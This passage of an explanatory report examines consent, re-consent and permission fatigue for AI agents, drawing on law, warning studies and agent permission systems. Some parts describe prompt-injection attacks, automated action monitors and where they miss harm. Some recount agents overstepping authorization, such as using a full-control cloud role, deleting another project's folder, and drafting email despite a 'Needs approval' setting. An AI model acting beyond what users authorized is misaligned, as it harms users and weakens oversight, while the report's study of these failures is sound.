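The threshold does not apply to the model's original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, says that under the guidelines, further development by that provider, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would therefore not create a new model in law.

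Compute is also a poor guide to how an agent's behavior will change. Replacing "draft a reply" with "reply" in a system prompt uses no training compute, but it could lead the agent to send replies instead of drafting them. The threshold determines who must document a model and meet a provider's other duties, so it would be a poor test for when to ask users to consent again.

### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

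The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes. The maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan. Suppose a company makes software that looks for skin cancer in photographs from two models of camera.

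1. The company describes the changes it intends to make. It might plan to retrain the software so that it also works with three newer cameras.
2. It explains how it will develop, test and introduce each change. For instance, the retrained version might have to find at least 95 percent of the cancers in a set of photographs that the company did not use for training.
3. It assesses the effects of the changes, including new risks and how the tests would control them. One such risk is that the new version might work less well on darker skin.

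If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the company can make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each one, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A retrained version that found only 93 percent of the cancers would fail the agreed test, so the company could not release it under the plan. A version that also diagnosed eczema would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

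Caption Guidance, made by Caption Health, gives medical staff live instructions for taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, and in a 2021 action plan on AI medical software the agency highlighted the company's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

### A change plan for an agent

The maker of the mail assistant could write a similar plan. The plan might allow a newer model if that model resists a set of misleading emails and never sends a message without confirmation in a thousand test tasks. It might also allow new search functions, but no new recipients for the user's data. The technical counterpart is a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that won't require new approval, fixed when the system is first approved. Either would be more informative than ChatGPT's option to enable all future actions, which neither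 describes those actions nor sets a test they must pass.

Medical software is easier to plan for because it usually has a narrow task and a measurable result. The skin cancer software either finds a cancer in a photograph or misses it. A mail assistant handles whatever people send, and its maker can't list every harmful message in advance. The FDA also reviews a device maker's plan before the maker can use it. No regulator has to approve such a plan for an ordinary mail assistant, so users would have to trust the company's choice of tests or rely on an outside auditor.

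A regulator's approval would not replace the user's consent. The FDA decides whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell, but a patient can still refuse to let a doctor use it. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place, so passing a conformity assessment gives a provider no new right to personal data. If the mail assistant's maker relied on consent and wanted to train a model on the office worker's messages, it would have to ask her even if the new model had passed every test. Her agreement would not relieve the company of any duty to test the model.

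## What experiments show about consent fatigue

Even if the law requires a company to ask for consent again, people may not read the request. Consent fatigue means approving requests without real consideration because there are too many or they are too burdensome. Studies of phones, browsers and coding agents show that this happens often, though people heed some warnings most of the time. Nearly all of the research concerns first or repeated requests, and very little concerns requests to approve something again after it has changed.

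### Four ways a request can fail

The office worker might click "Allow" without making a real decision when her assistant asks to send mail from a mailbox she shares with colleagues. Researchers need different measurements to find out why.

| Problem | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | She clicks without looking at the text | Track her eyes, or ask her right afterward what the request said |
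| Not understanding | She reads the request but doesn't realize that colleagues' mail is involved | Ask her what the assistant can now do |
| Habituation | She has seen so many similar requests that she pays less attention to each one | Compare her responses to early and late requests that carry the same risk |
| Giving up | She could judge the request but no longer thinks it is worth the effort | Ask her why she clicked, or count the people who turn requests off |

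The remedies differ too. Clearer wording could help someone who misunderstands a request, but not someone who never reads it. Habituation is largely involuntary, so telling people to be more careful may not help much. Someone who has given up might start reading again if requests were rarer and more of them mattered.

### Noticing and understanding permissions

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the old Android screen that listed an app's permissions before installation. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app.

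People tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, so Felt and colleagues also met 25 users in a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers did not mention permissions beforehand. Of the 24 people they counted, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew that the screen listed them, and ten did not know this. The share who looked, 17 percent, matches the survey, but with so few people the true figure could be from 5 to 37 percent.

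Understanding was also poor. In the survey, 302 people each answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, and only eight got all three right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right choice and no wrong ones. By that standard 21 percent of the answers were correct, but 53 percent included at least one right choice. Many people had a rough idea of a permission but misjudged its limits. For example, Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people knew that it let an app place calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card.

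Felt and colleagues asked 25 people in a coffee shop whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, no better than guessing. To answer correctly, a person had to know that Android has a separate permission for sending texts, then check whether it was on the app's permission list. Approving a change to an AI assistant requires similar knowledge. Someone who doesn't know what the assistant could already do can't tell what a new permission adds unless the request explains it.

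The interviews also contained signs of fatigue. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. One woman had stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps requested it. These remarks could reflect either habituation or giving up, and interviews like these can't show which.

Five of the 25 participants could describe in detail a time they refused to install an app because of its permissions. Two of those five did badly when asked to explain permissions, so neither refusing nor approving an app proves that someone understands its permissions.

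### Why a phone can't ask every time

Android has since switched to asking for a permission when an app first needs it. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured what would happen if phones asked at every use instead. They gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and recorded 27 million permission requests by apps. Most people would not care about many of these, such as checks on whether the phone was online.

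Wijesekera and colleagues looked more closely at 12 permissions, including those for location, browsing history and text messages, which Felt and others had suggested granting at the moment of use. They counted 5,111 requests a day per person that exposed sensitive data, or about 213 an hour. The total was more than twice as high when they included requests that exposed nothing, such as a check on whether Wi-Fi was on. Even at the lower rate, a phone that asked every time would interrupt its owner about every 17 seconds, day and night.

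Asking only at first use avoids the interruptions, but the approval then covers many uses the person never sees. Three-quarters of the 27 million requests came when the person had no visible sign that the app was running, and in 60 percent of cases the screen was off.

After the week, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had used one of the 12 permissions. They said they would have blocked 149 of these 423 requests, or 35 percent. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. One participant, for example, could not see why an alarm clock needed their location.

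Participants gave these answers after researchers pointed out each request and gave them time to think, so the 35 percent doesn't predict what they would have clicked in the middle of a game. It does show that people have preferences about such requests, so if they approve nearly everything on a busy day, the reason may not be indifference. A follow-up by the same group, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), proposed that phones settle the clear cases automatically and ask users only about the rest.

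### Warnings that most people heed

Results for browser warnings are more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during May, June and early July 2013. The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics and were browsing as usual. The table shows the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the website.

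| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. The warnings about harmful software and fake sites filled the whole page, made leaving easy, and were almost always right. SSL warnings are less reliable, because a badly configured website can cause one without any attack. An agent's permission prompts are even less reliable, since most concern harmless actions.

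Chrome's SSL warning had a much higher click-through rate than Firefox's, partly because of how the browsers counted. Firefox could remember that a person had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times. That person clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox, or 50 percent, and nine of ten in Chrome, or 90 percent, despite making the same decisions. Chrome also blocked access when certain important sites failed the certificate check, and its figures left those cases out. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this omission could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

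Repetition may also have mattered. More than half of Chrome's SSL warnings appeared because the browser didn't trust the issuer of the site's certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity. People clicked through 81.8 percent of these warnings. Expired certificates caused 17.6 percent of the warnings, and people clicked through 57.4 percent of those. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds for the more common warning, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

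Akhawe and Felt consider this evidence of fatigue but also offer another explanation. An expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work normally, so the warning comes as a surprise. If the second explanation is right, people pay more attention when something familiar has changed, which would make them more likely to pay attention to consent requests that follow a change. Which explanation is correct can't be determined from the browser data.

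Requiring more clicks didn't seem to make people heed browser warnings more often. Chrome required two clicks to get past its warnings about harmful software and fake sites, and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users went ahead more often. In Firefox's three-click SSL warning, 84 percent of those who made the first two clicks also made the third, so people apparently decide once and then click as many times as necessary.

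Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning so that its layout and colors steered people toward the safe choice, which raised the share who heeded it from 37 to 62 percent. Steering people this way is useful when one answer is nearly always right. But when an assistant asks for permission to send mail, neither answer is nearly always right, and the same techniques could push people toward whichever choice the company prefers.

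Click counts don't show why people click through a warning. Someone may have ignored it, or may know that the site belongs to her own office and is safe. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) therefore asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users for their reasons right after they responded to a real warning.

### How attention fades

Habituation can begin almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

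*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured how attention to repeated warnings changed over five days. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner, where they rated the severity of 40 warnings that each appeared four times. The average number of places where their eyes paused fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that varied in appearance, for example by turning red, adding a symbol or shaking.

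The first experiment showed people 160 warnings a day while they lay in a scanner, which is unlike everyday life, and it measured attention rather than decisions. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in everyday conditions. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded apps to their own phones from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Each weekday the students had to pick three of ten apps, and the store showed them an app's permissions before they installed it.

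The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Every student had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause their later mistakes. The students saw an average of 4.74 permission screens per weekday, and about a third of them included a forbidden permission.

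At the start, the students rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose permission screen always looked the same rejected 55 percent, compared with 76 percent for those whose screen kept changing its appearance. Students also did better after a break of a day or more.

Some of the decline may have come from students growing careless because nothing bad happened when they broke the rules, or because they wanted to finish the day's task. But both groups had these reasons, so the changing appearance is the most likely explanation for the 21-point difference between them. The experiment lasted only three weeks, and people might eventually get used to a changing screen too.

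Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In an online experiment, people who had seen a frequent notification unrelated to security were less attentive to a one-time security warning and less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how similar the two messages looked. An agent that uses the same dialog for routine actions and important changes may therefore train people to ignore the important changes, even if they are rare.

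### Permission prompts from a coding agent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test involving an AI agent. Claude Code had normally asked developers for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would make most of these decisions by default, and published data to justify the change.

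Claude Code users had been approving 97 percent of permission prompts. When they were instead shown a plan for a whole task, they rejected 39 percent of the plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

The 97 percent figure alone can't establish this. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 prompts, 30 of them dangerous. If she reads them all carefully and rejects exactly those 30, she approves 97 percent. If she reads nothing and rejects 30 at random, she also approves 97 percent but stops only about one dangerous command. An approval rate measures attention only if someone knows which requests deserved a refusal.

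The figure for plans is also hard to interpret. A developer may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design, and a plan gives her more to disagree with than a single command does. The 39 percent figure does at least show that people don't accept everything an agent proposes.

Anthropic's data on settings are better evidence that people give up. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Some of these users may have had good reasons, such as working on a disposable machine. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for MCP tools, where tired users choose "Always Allow" and so approve later actions they have never seen.

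#### The test with 1,053 people

To measure attention directly, Anthropic needed prompts it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

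The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. Using both would have blocked 943, only six more than the automated check alone.

The testers got worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like habituation within the session, but that can't explain most of the failures, since the failure rate was already above 80 percent early on. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment. Anthropic's figures don't separate these causes.

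The decline may have more than one cause. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

#### How far the result applies

The study has several other limits:

- Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and used it to support a decision about its own product.
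- The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted file would have cost them nothing. A developer might look harder at a command that could destroy a year of her own work.
- Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. The study can estimate the average for the whole group, but not how consistent any one person is.
- Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the automated check stopped, but not how many harmless ones they stopped by mistake. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

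Artificial settings have misled researchers before. Akhawe and Felt recount a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In real use, people clicked through Firefox's SSL warning much less often than participants had in the laboratory. Anthropic's testers may likewise have been less careful than developers are at work, though knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful.

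An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, compared with 11 percent of the commands in the later study. With only 52 cases, the difference could be due to chance. The article also reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It calls the check "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

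Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The comparison avoids the artificial setting of an experiment, but users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. An AI model rather than a person graded the harm.

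The study provides strong evidence that a person answering dozens of routine prompts is a poor safeguard against one dangerous command. It provides much weaker evidence about a developer who occasionally sees a request about her own project, and no evidence about whether people can judge a change to the agent itself.

### Cookie banners

The repeated consent request most familiar to Europeans is the cookie banner, which asks website visitors to accept tracking. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed 40 people different banners as they browsed. Removing the refuse button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

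The problem here is effort more than habituation. People who would have refused with one click accepted when refusing took several. A high acceptance rate for cookies is therefore weak evidence of real consent, as is a high approval rate for an agent's commands, and a company can use the layout to get the answer it wants.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that addressed both the layout and the repetition of consent requests. Websites would have to let people refuse with a single click, and after a refusal they could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. They could still ask for consent to use the data for a new purpose.

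### Requests that follow a change

The studies above tested how people respond to a first request or to a series of similar ones. Two other experiments are closer to re-consent because they tested whether people notice new text in a familiar dialog.

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested designs that draw attention to the most important part of a dialog, some of which briefly prevent a risky click. In one test, online workers saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately, according to the review by Vance and colleagues. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) compared four rates of repetition. Showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed the change immediately by two-thirds.

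These results suggest that an agent should not announce a new capability by changing a line in a dialog its user sees every day. But the participants had not approved software whose abilities then changed. They also saw the new text soon after the old, whereas an app or agent may not ask again for months. In that time, users' attention may recover, but they may also forget what they approved.

Evidence on how people respond to real consent requests after a change is mostly anecdotal. In *Anumati*, Ravi Kiran Kadaboina recalls building a system for a consumer technology company that kept every version of its terms of service. When the terms changed, the system blocked each user's next session until they accepted the new version. The median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds, too short to read a legal document. This is one engineer's recollection, and it omits the number of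 users and the length of the terms. It also doesn't show whether people would have read a single sentence about what had changed.

The browser extension that lost 50,000 users after asking for a new permission suggests the opposite, although Chrome treated people who never responded as having refused. Neither case shows how many people understood the change.

Requests about changes should be rarer than requests about actions. By the estimate given earlier for ten popular third-party MCP servers, a client that asked only about wider powers would make about one request per working day. The students in the app store experiment saw nearly five, and their attention fell considerably in three weeks. Attention might fall more slowly with one a day, but nobody has measured this, and the same people may be answering dozens of prompts about individual actions.

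None of these studies let people use software, changed what it could do and then tested whether they understood the new request. An experiment could do this with the mail assistant. After the assistant had spent several weeks only drafting replies, some users would see a request describing its new ability to send them, and others would see the full list of permissions again. Some requests would have to concern trivial changes, so that researchers could distinguish users who were paying attention from those who approved or refused everything. A week later, the researchers could ask each person what the assistant could now do and whether that was what they wanted.

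## Ways to ask less often without losing consent

People pay less attention to requests as they get more of them, so several researchers and companies have tried to cut the requests that matter least. Their methods all move part of the decision from the person to software or to someone else.

| Method | What the person decides | What software or someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse an earlier answer | How far the answer extends | Whether a new action falls within it |
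| Show the consequence | Whether to allow the action | What the action would bring about |
| Automated review | The task, and usually whether to use the reviewer | Whether each action may run |
| Administrator or delay | Nothing, or the same question later | An administrator answers for everyone, or the old version runs in the meantime |

### Reusing an answer within a boundary

"Always allow" is the crudest way to reuse an answer. ConLeash, a program that Li and colleagues built for MCP tools, lets the user put a boundary around the answer. It describes each call by where the data comes from, where the data goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. A new call runs without a prompt only if it stays inside an earlier approval on all four counts:

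φ ⊑ φ′ ⟺ (lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′) ∧ (lₒ ⊑ lₒ′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′).

Here φ is the new call, φ′ is the approved boundary, and ⊑ means "is no broader than". The source is lᵢ, the destination is lₒ, the sensitivity is τ, and the effects are E. Mathematicians call such an ordering a lattice. Some approvals are broader than others, but permission to read a whole disk is neither broader nor narrower than permission to edit one folder.

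Suppose the office worker asks her assistant to answer a customer's question about prices, and lets it read ordinary files in her sales folder.

| Later call | What is broader than before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another price list in the folder | Nothing | Runs |
| Search her whole home folder | Source | Asks |
| Read a file of passwords in the sales folder | Sensitivity | Asks |
| Delete an old price list | Effect | Asks |
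| Send a price list to an outside server | Destination and effect | Asks |

ConLeash's permission prompts let the user choose how much to allow, such as this file only or everything in the folder. The user can also set fixed rules in ordinary language, for example never to send files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through later steps, so compressing a private file before emailing it doesn't get around the rule.

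The boundary applies to each call, so it still holds after someone changes the agent's model or instructions. If the worker had approved only drafting, and her employer then changed the instruction from "draft a reply" to "reply", ConLeash should prompt her the first time the agent tries to send.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, who also used an ordinary interface that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for each tool. ConLeash let 41.9 percent of tool calls through because an earlier answer covered them. This figure doesn't measure the reduction in prompts relative to the ordinary interface, where "Always Allow" also removes prompts. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the ordinary interface. They seem to have been more willing to grant a lasting permission when it had limits. Fifteen of the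 16 preferred ConLeash, though one of its developers was on a video call with them throughout each session.

In recordings of 50 real work sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. Li and colleagues identified those calls using their own definition of a boundary, so the result doesn't measure how many of them users would have wanted to hear about. The calls also averaged almost six per session, which is still a fair number of prompts.

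ConLeash uses an AI model to classify calls, and the model sometimes put similar calls in different categories, which caused needless prompts. ConLeash can't express a time limit or tell a colleague's address from an outsider's in a calendar invitation. It also assumes that the tools' suppliers are not malicious. If a supplier secretly changed what a tool did with the same arguments, ConLeash could still apply the user's old answer.

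### Letting permissions shrink but not grow

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let software adjust an agent's permissions during a task. An AI model writes a list of allowed tool calls based on the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. A separate program, which uses logic rather than an AI model, compares the lists. If A(P) is the set of calls the current list allows and A(P′) is the set the new one would allow, the new list takes effect automatically only when

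A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other revision needs approval. In their main example, a user tells an agent to do what Alice's email asks:

1. The first list allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The new list adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The next list allows posts only to that name, so it takes effect automatically.
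4. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and adds a tool for sending email, the revision needs approval again.

This is the same principle as asking for consent when a tool's schema widens, but applied to the agent's permissions. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, only 6 percent of revisions needed approval.

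The approvals contributed little to the safety results. A narrow first list that never changed reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 2.5 percent. The share was 1.0 percent in a test where the software accepted every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, and zero when a person reviewed the first list and every expansion. A tired user might do no better than the automatic setting.

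Progent can also require approval twice for the same power. It compares each revision with the current list, so if the user approved posting to anyone on Slack and Progent later narrowed that to one recipient, it needs new approval to add a second.

### When people decline to decide in advance

A user could avoid more prompts by setting general rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private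 information.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them stopped only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for the group that judged every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked.

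Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. They may have assumed the rules had already removed the worst requests. The categories were also broad, so neither "allow" nor "never" for all spending suits a person who wants an airport taxi but not a lounge pass. But the broad categories don't explain the choices about private information. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" there, even though it would have blocked only actions they hadn't requested. ConLeash avoids part of the difficulty by waiting for a real request before asking how widely the answer should apply.

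### Showing the consequence and the difference

Some prompts waste attention because they describe a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handle files, and uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of them. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval prompt around the effect of the agent's action. In their example, a user tells an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user would see nothing wrong in an ordinary prompt, because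 the recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless.

Their prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles:

- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact action, taken from a trusted record instead of the agent's description.
- It states the combined effect of this action and earlier ones, here that the attachment was built from the full invoices.
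- It links that statement to the recorded events, and shows any gaps in the evidence.

The prompt leaves the person to judge whether the effect breaks the restriction. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four versions of the prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
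| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two rows cover the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of organizing those facts around the consequence. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower when the facts were organized this way. The 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The format probably helps, but the study is too small to establish it. Half the requests were harmful, so the volunteers also expected trouble more often than an office worker would.

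The design fails if the summary is wrong or leaves something out. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software on 120 harmful requests, it identified 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. People who trusted the summary might approve the requests the software missed more readily than they would with a plain log. The new prompt also did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

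None of the volunteers was approving software that had changed since an earlier approval. *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, comes closer to showing users how a new request differs from what they already approved. When it refuses an action, its dashboard displays only the access the agent still lacks. If an agent with permission to read July's calendar tried to read July and August, the user should see a request for August only.

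When a prompt shows only the missing part, people may overlook what the new access allows in combination with the old, a weakness Denniss identified in OAuth. A prompt for the mail assistant could combine the two designs: "You have let this assistant read your mail and save drafts. The new version can also send messages in your name, to anyone, before you see them." This prompt would take longer to read than "Allow mail access?", so it suits rare requests about new powers better than dozens of daily ones.

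### An automated reviewer for routine actions

Auto mode in Claude Code removes most requests to approve individual actions. According to Anthropic, read-only actions and edits to files in the current project normally run without review. An AI model checks most other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside tools, for effects such as destroying data or sending it outside the organization, and for whether the user authorized those effects. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check clears most false alarms.

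If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops. This rule catches an agent that is blocked repeatedly, but the user is never asked about a single important action that the reviewer wrongly allows.

The reviewer can prevent damage. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked it.

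The rate of serious unrequested harm was 2.4 percent in real auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent with manual approval. These rates count only harm graded 7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of manual or auto mode sessions they flagged. If they had flagged one in 100 manual sessions and one in 30 auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would have made up 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.08 percent of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. The figures are encouraging, but they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

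Another test shows how hard it is to separate the reviewer's contribution from the model's. Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try to mislead three Claude models with hidden instructions. No attack succeeded with auto mode on, but even without permission checks, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models.

Auto mode used to be just for programmers. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, on all plans except free and Enterprise.

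### Letting an administrator decide, or waiting

A company administrator can consent once for a thousand employees, as administrators already do when they approve apps for work accounts. The administrator may also have the time and knowledge to examine a change properly. Anthropic relied on administrators in this way when it introduced auto mode. Individual subscribers who had not chosen a setting received a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Enterprise customers kept the old setting while their administrators reviewed the change, and administrators on the Team plan could set a default for everyone.

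An administrator's decision can leave an employee with no say. Progent, designed by Shi and colleagues, lets an organization, a developer and a user each write permission rules, in that order of priority. It applies lower-ranking rules only when the higher-ranking ones neither allow nor forbid a call. If the employer explicitly allowed the assistant to search an employee's mail, her own rule against it would have no effect. Applying the stricter rule instead would preserve both the employer's limits and hers.

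Some of the people affected may not work for the company. A customer who writes to the office worker, for example, has not approved the assistant or the administrator's choice. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that agents' actions affect bystanders who never dealt with them, and that agents acting for several people may need a procedure for group consent.

The other option is to keep the old version running until the person answers, as Firefox does with extensions and GitHub with its apps. The person still makes every decision but can choose a convenient time, and the software can combine several requests into one. Someone with ten popular MCP servers, who by the earlier estimate would get about 22 requests a month under the widening rule, could review about five changes together every Friday.

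Waiting works only if the old version remains available and safe to use. A provider may retire the old model, and the supplier of an online tool may stop running the old code. A security fix should not have to wait for approval of an unrelated feature, so suppliers would need to release the two separately.

### Whether an automated reviewer can consent for someone

An automated reviewer can judge whether an action is dangerous, but a person may object to a safe action. If the mail assistant's maker wanted to use the office worker's messages to study how her team gets along, a reviewer might find no security risk. She could still refuse, and inspecting the software would not reveal whether she would.

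Auto mode's mistakes show that consent can be hard to interpret even after someone has given it. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For instance, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

Li and colleagues also ran their 50 recorded work sessions through auto mode, which stopped 6 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in scope, because auto mode checks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what each earlier approval covered.

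One reply to the objection is that a person who turns on auto mode has chosen to delegate these decisions, and people often delegate important decisions. This reply is convincing when the commands serve a task she assigned. It is weaker when they serve a new purpose she had no reason to expect when she delegated, and weaker still for someone whose new sessions started in auto mode by default.

People who click "Allow" without reading haven't meaningfully consented, which is a good reason to ask less often and to stop relying on such clicks for safety. But when software decides for them, the decision still isn't theirs.

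Even if a reviewer learned to predict her answers accurately, she should normally still be asked, just as you would normally ask a neighbor before borrowing a ladder you know he would gladly lend. Where the GDPR requires consent, a prediction would not be enough, because she must clearly indicate her agreement herself.

The objection therefore applies to relatively few decisions. If the office worker has already approved drafting, she doesn't need to consent to each draft, and an automated check can look for mistakes. When the assistant gains a new power or its maker wants to use her mail for a new purpose, the reviewer can block the change or pass the question on. It can't accept the change for her unless she has already authorized that kind of change.

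Some products blur this distinction. In tests in May and June 2026, *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". An AI model appeared to have approved the action, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely.

When an automated reviewer refers an action it considers excessive to the user, she may still approve it. In a third group in Yan's experiment, the reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46 percent of them. Yan counts these approvals as failures of protection, but some may have been real choices. Participants most often approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight (37 times out of 44), which a traveler might reasonably want.

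## Which changes should end an agent's approval

When part of an agent changes, its approval can continue, shrink or end. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing among these outcomes, and the rules disagree even about a simple agent. Suppose the office worker has approved a mail assistant that may read her mailbox and save drafts in it, but may not send anything. Over the next few months, six things happen:

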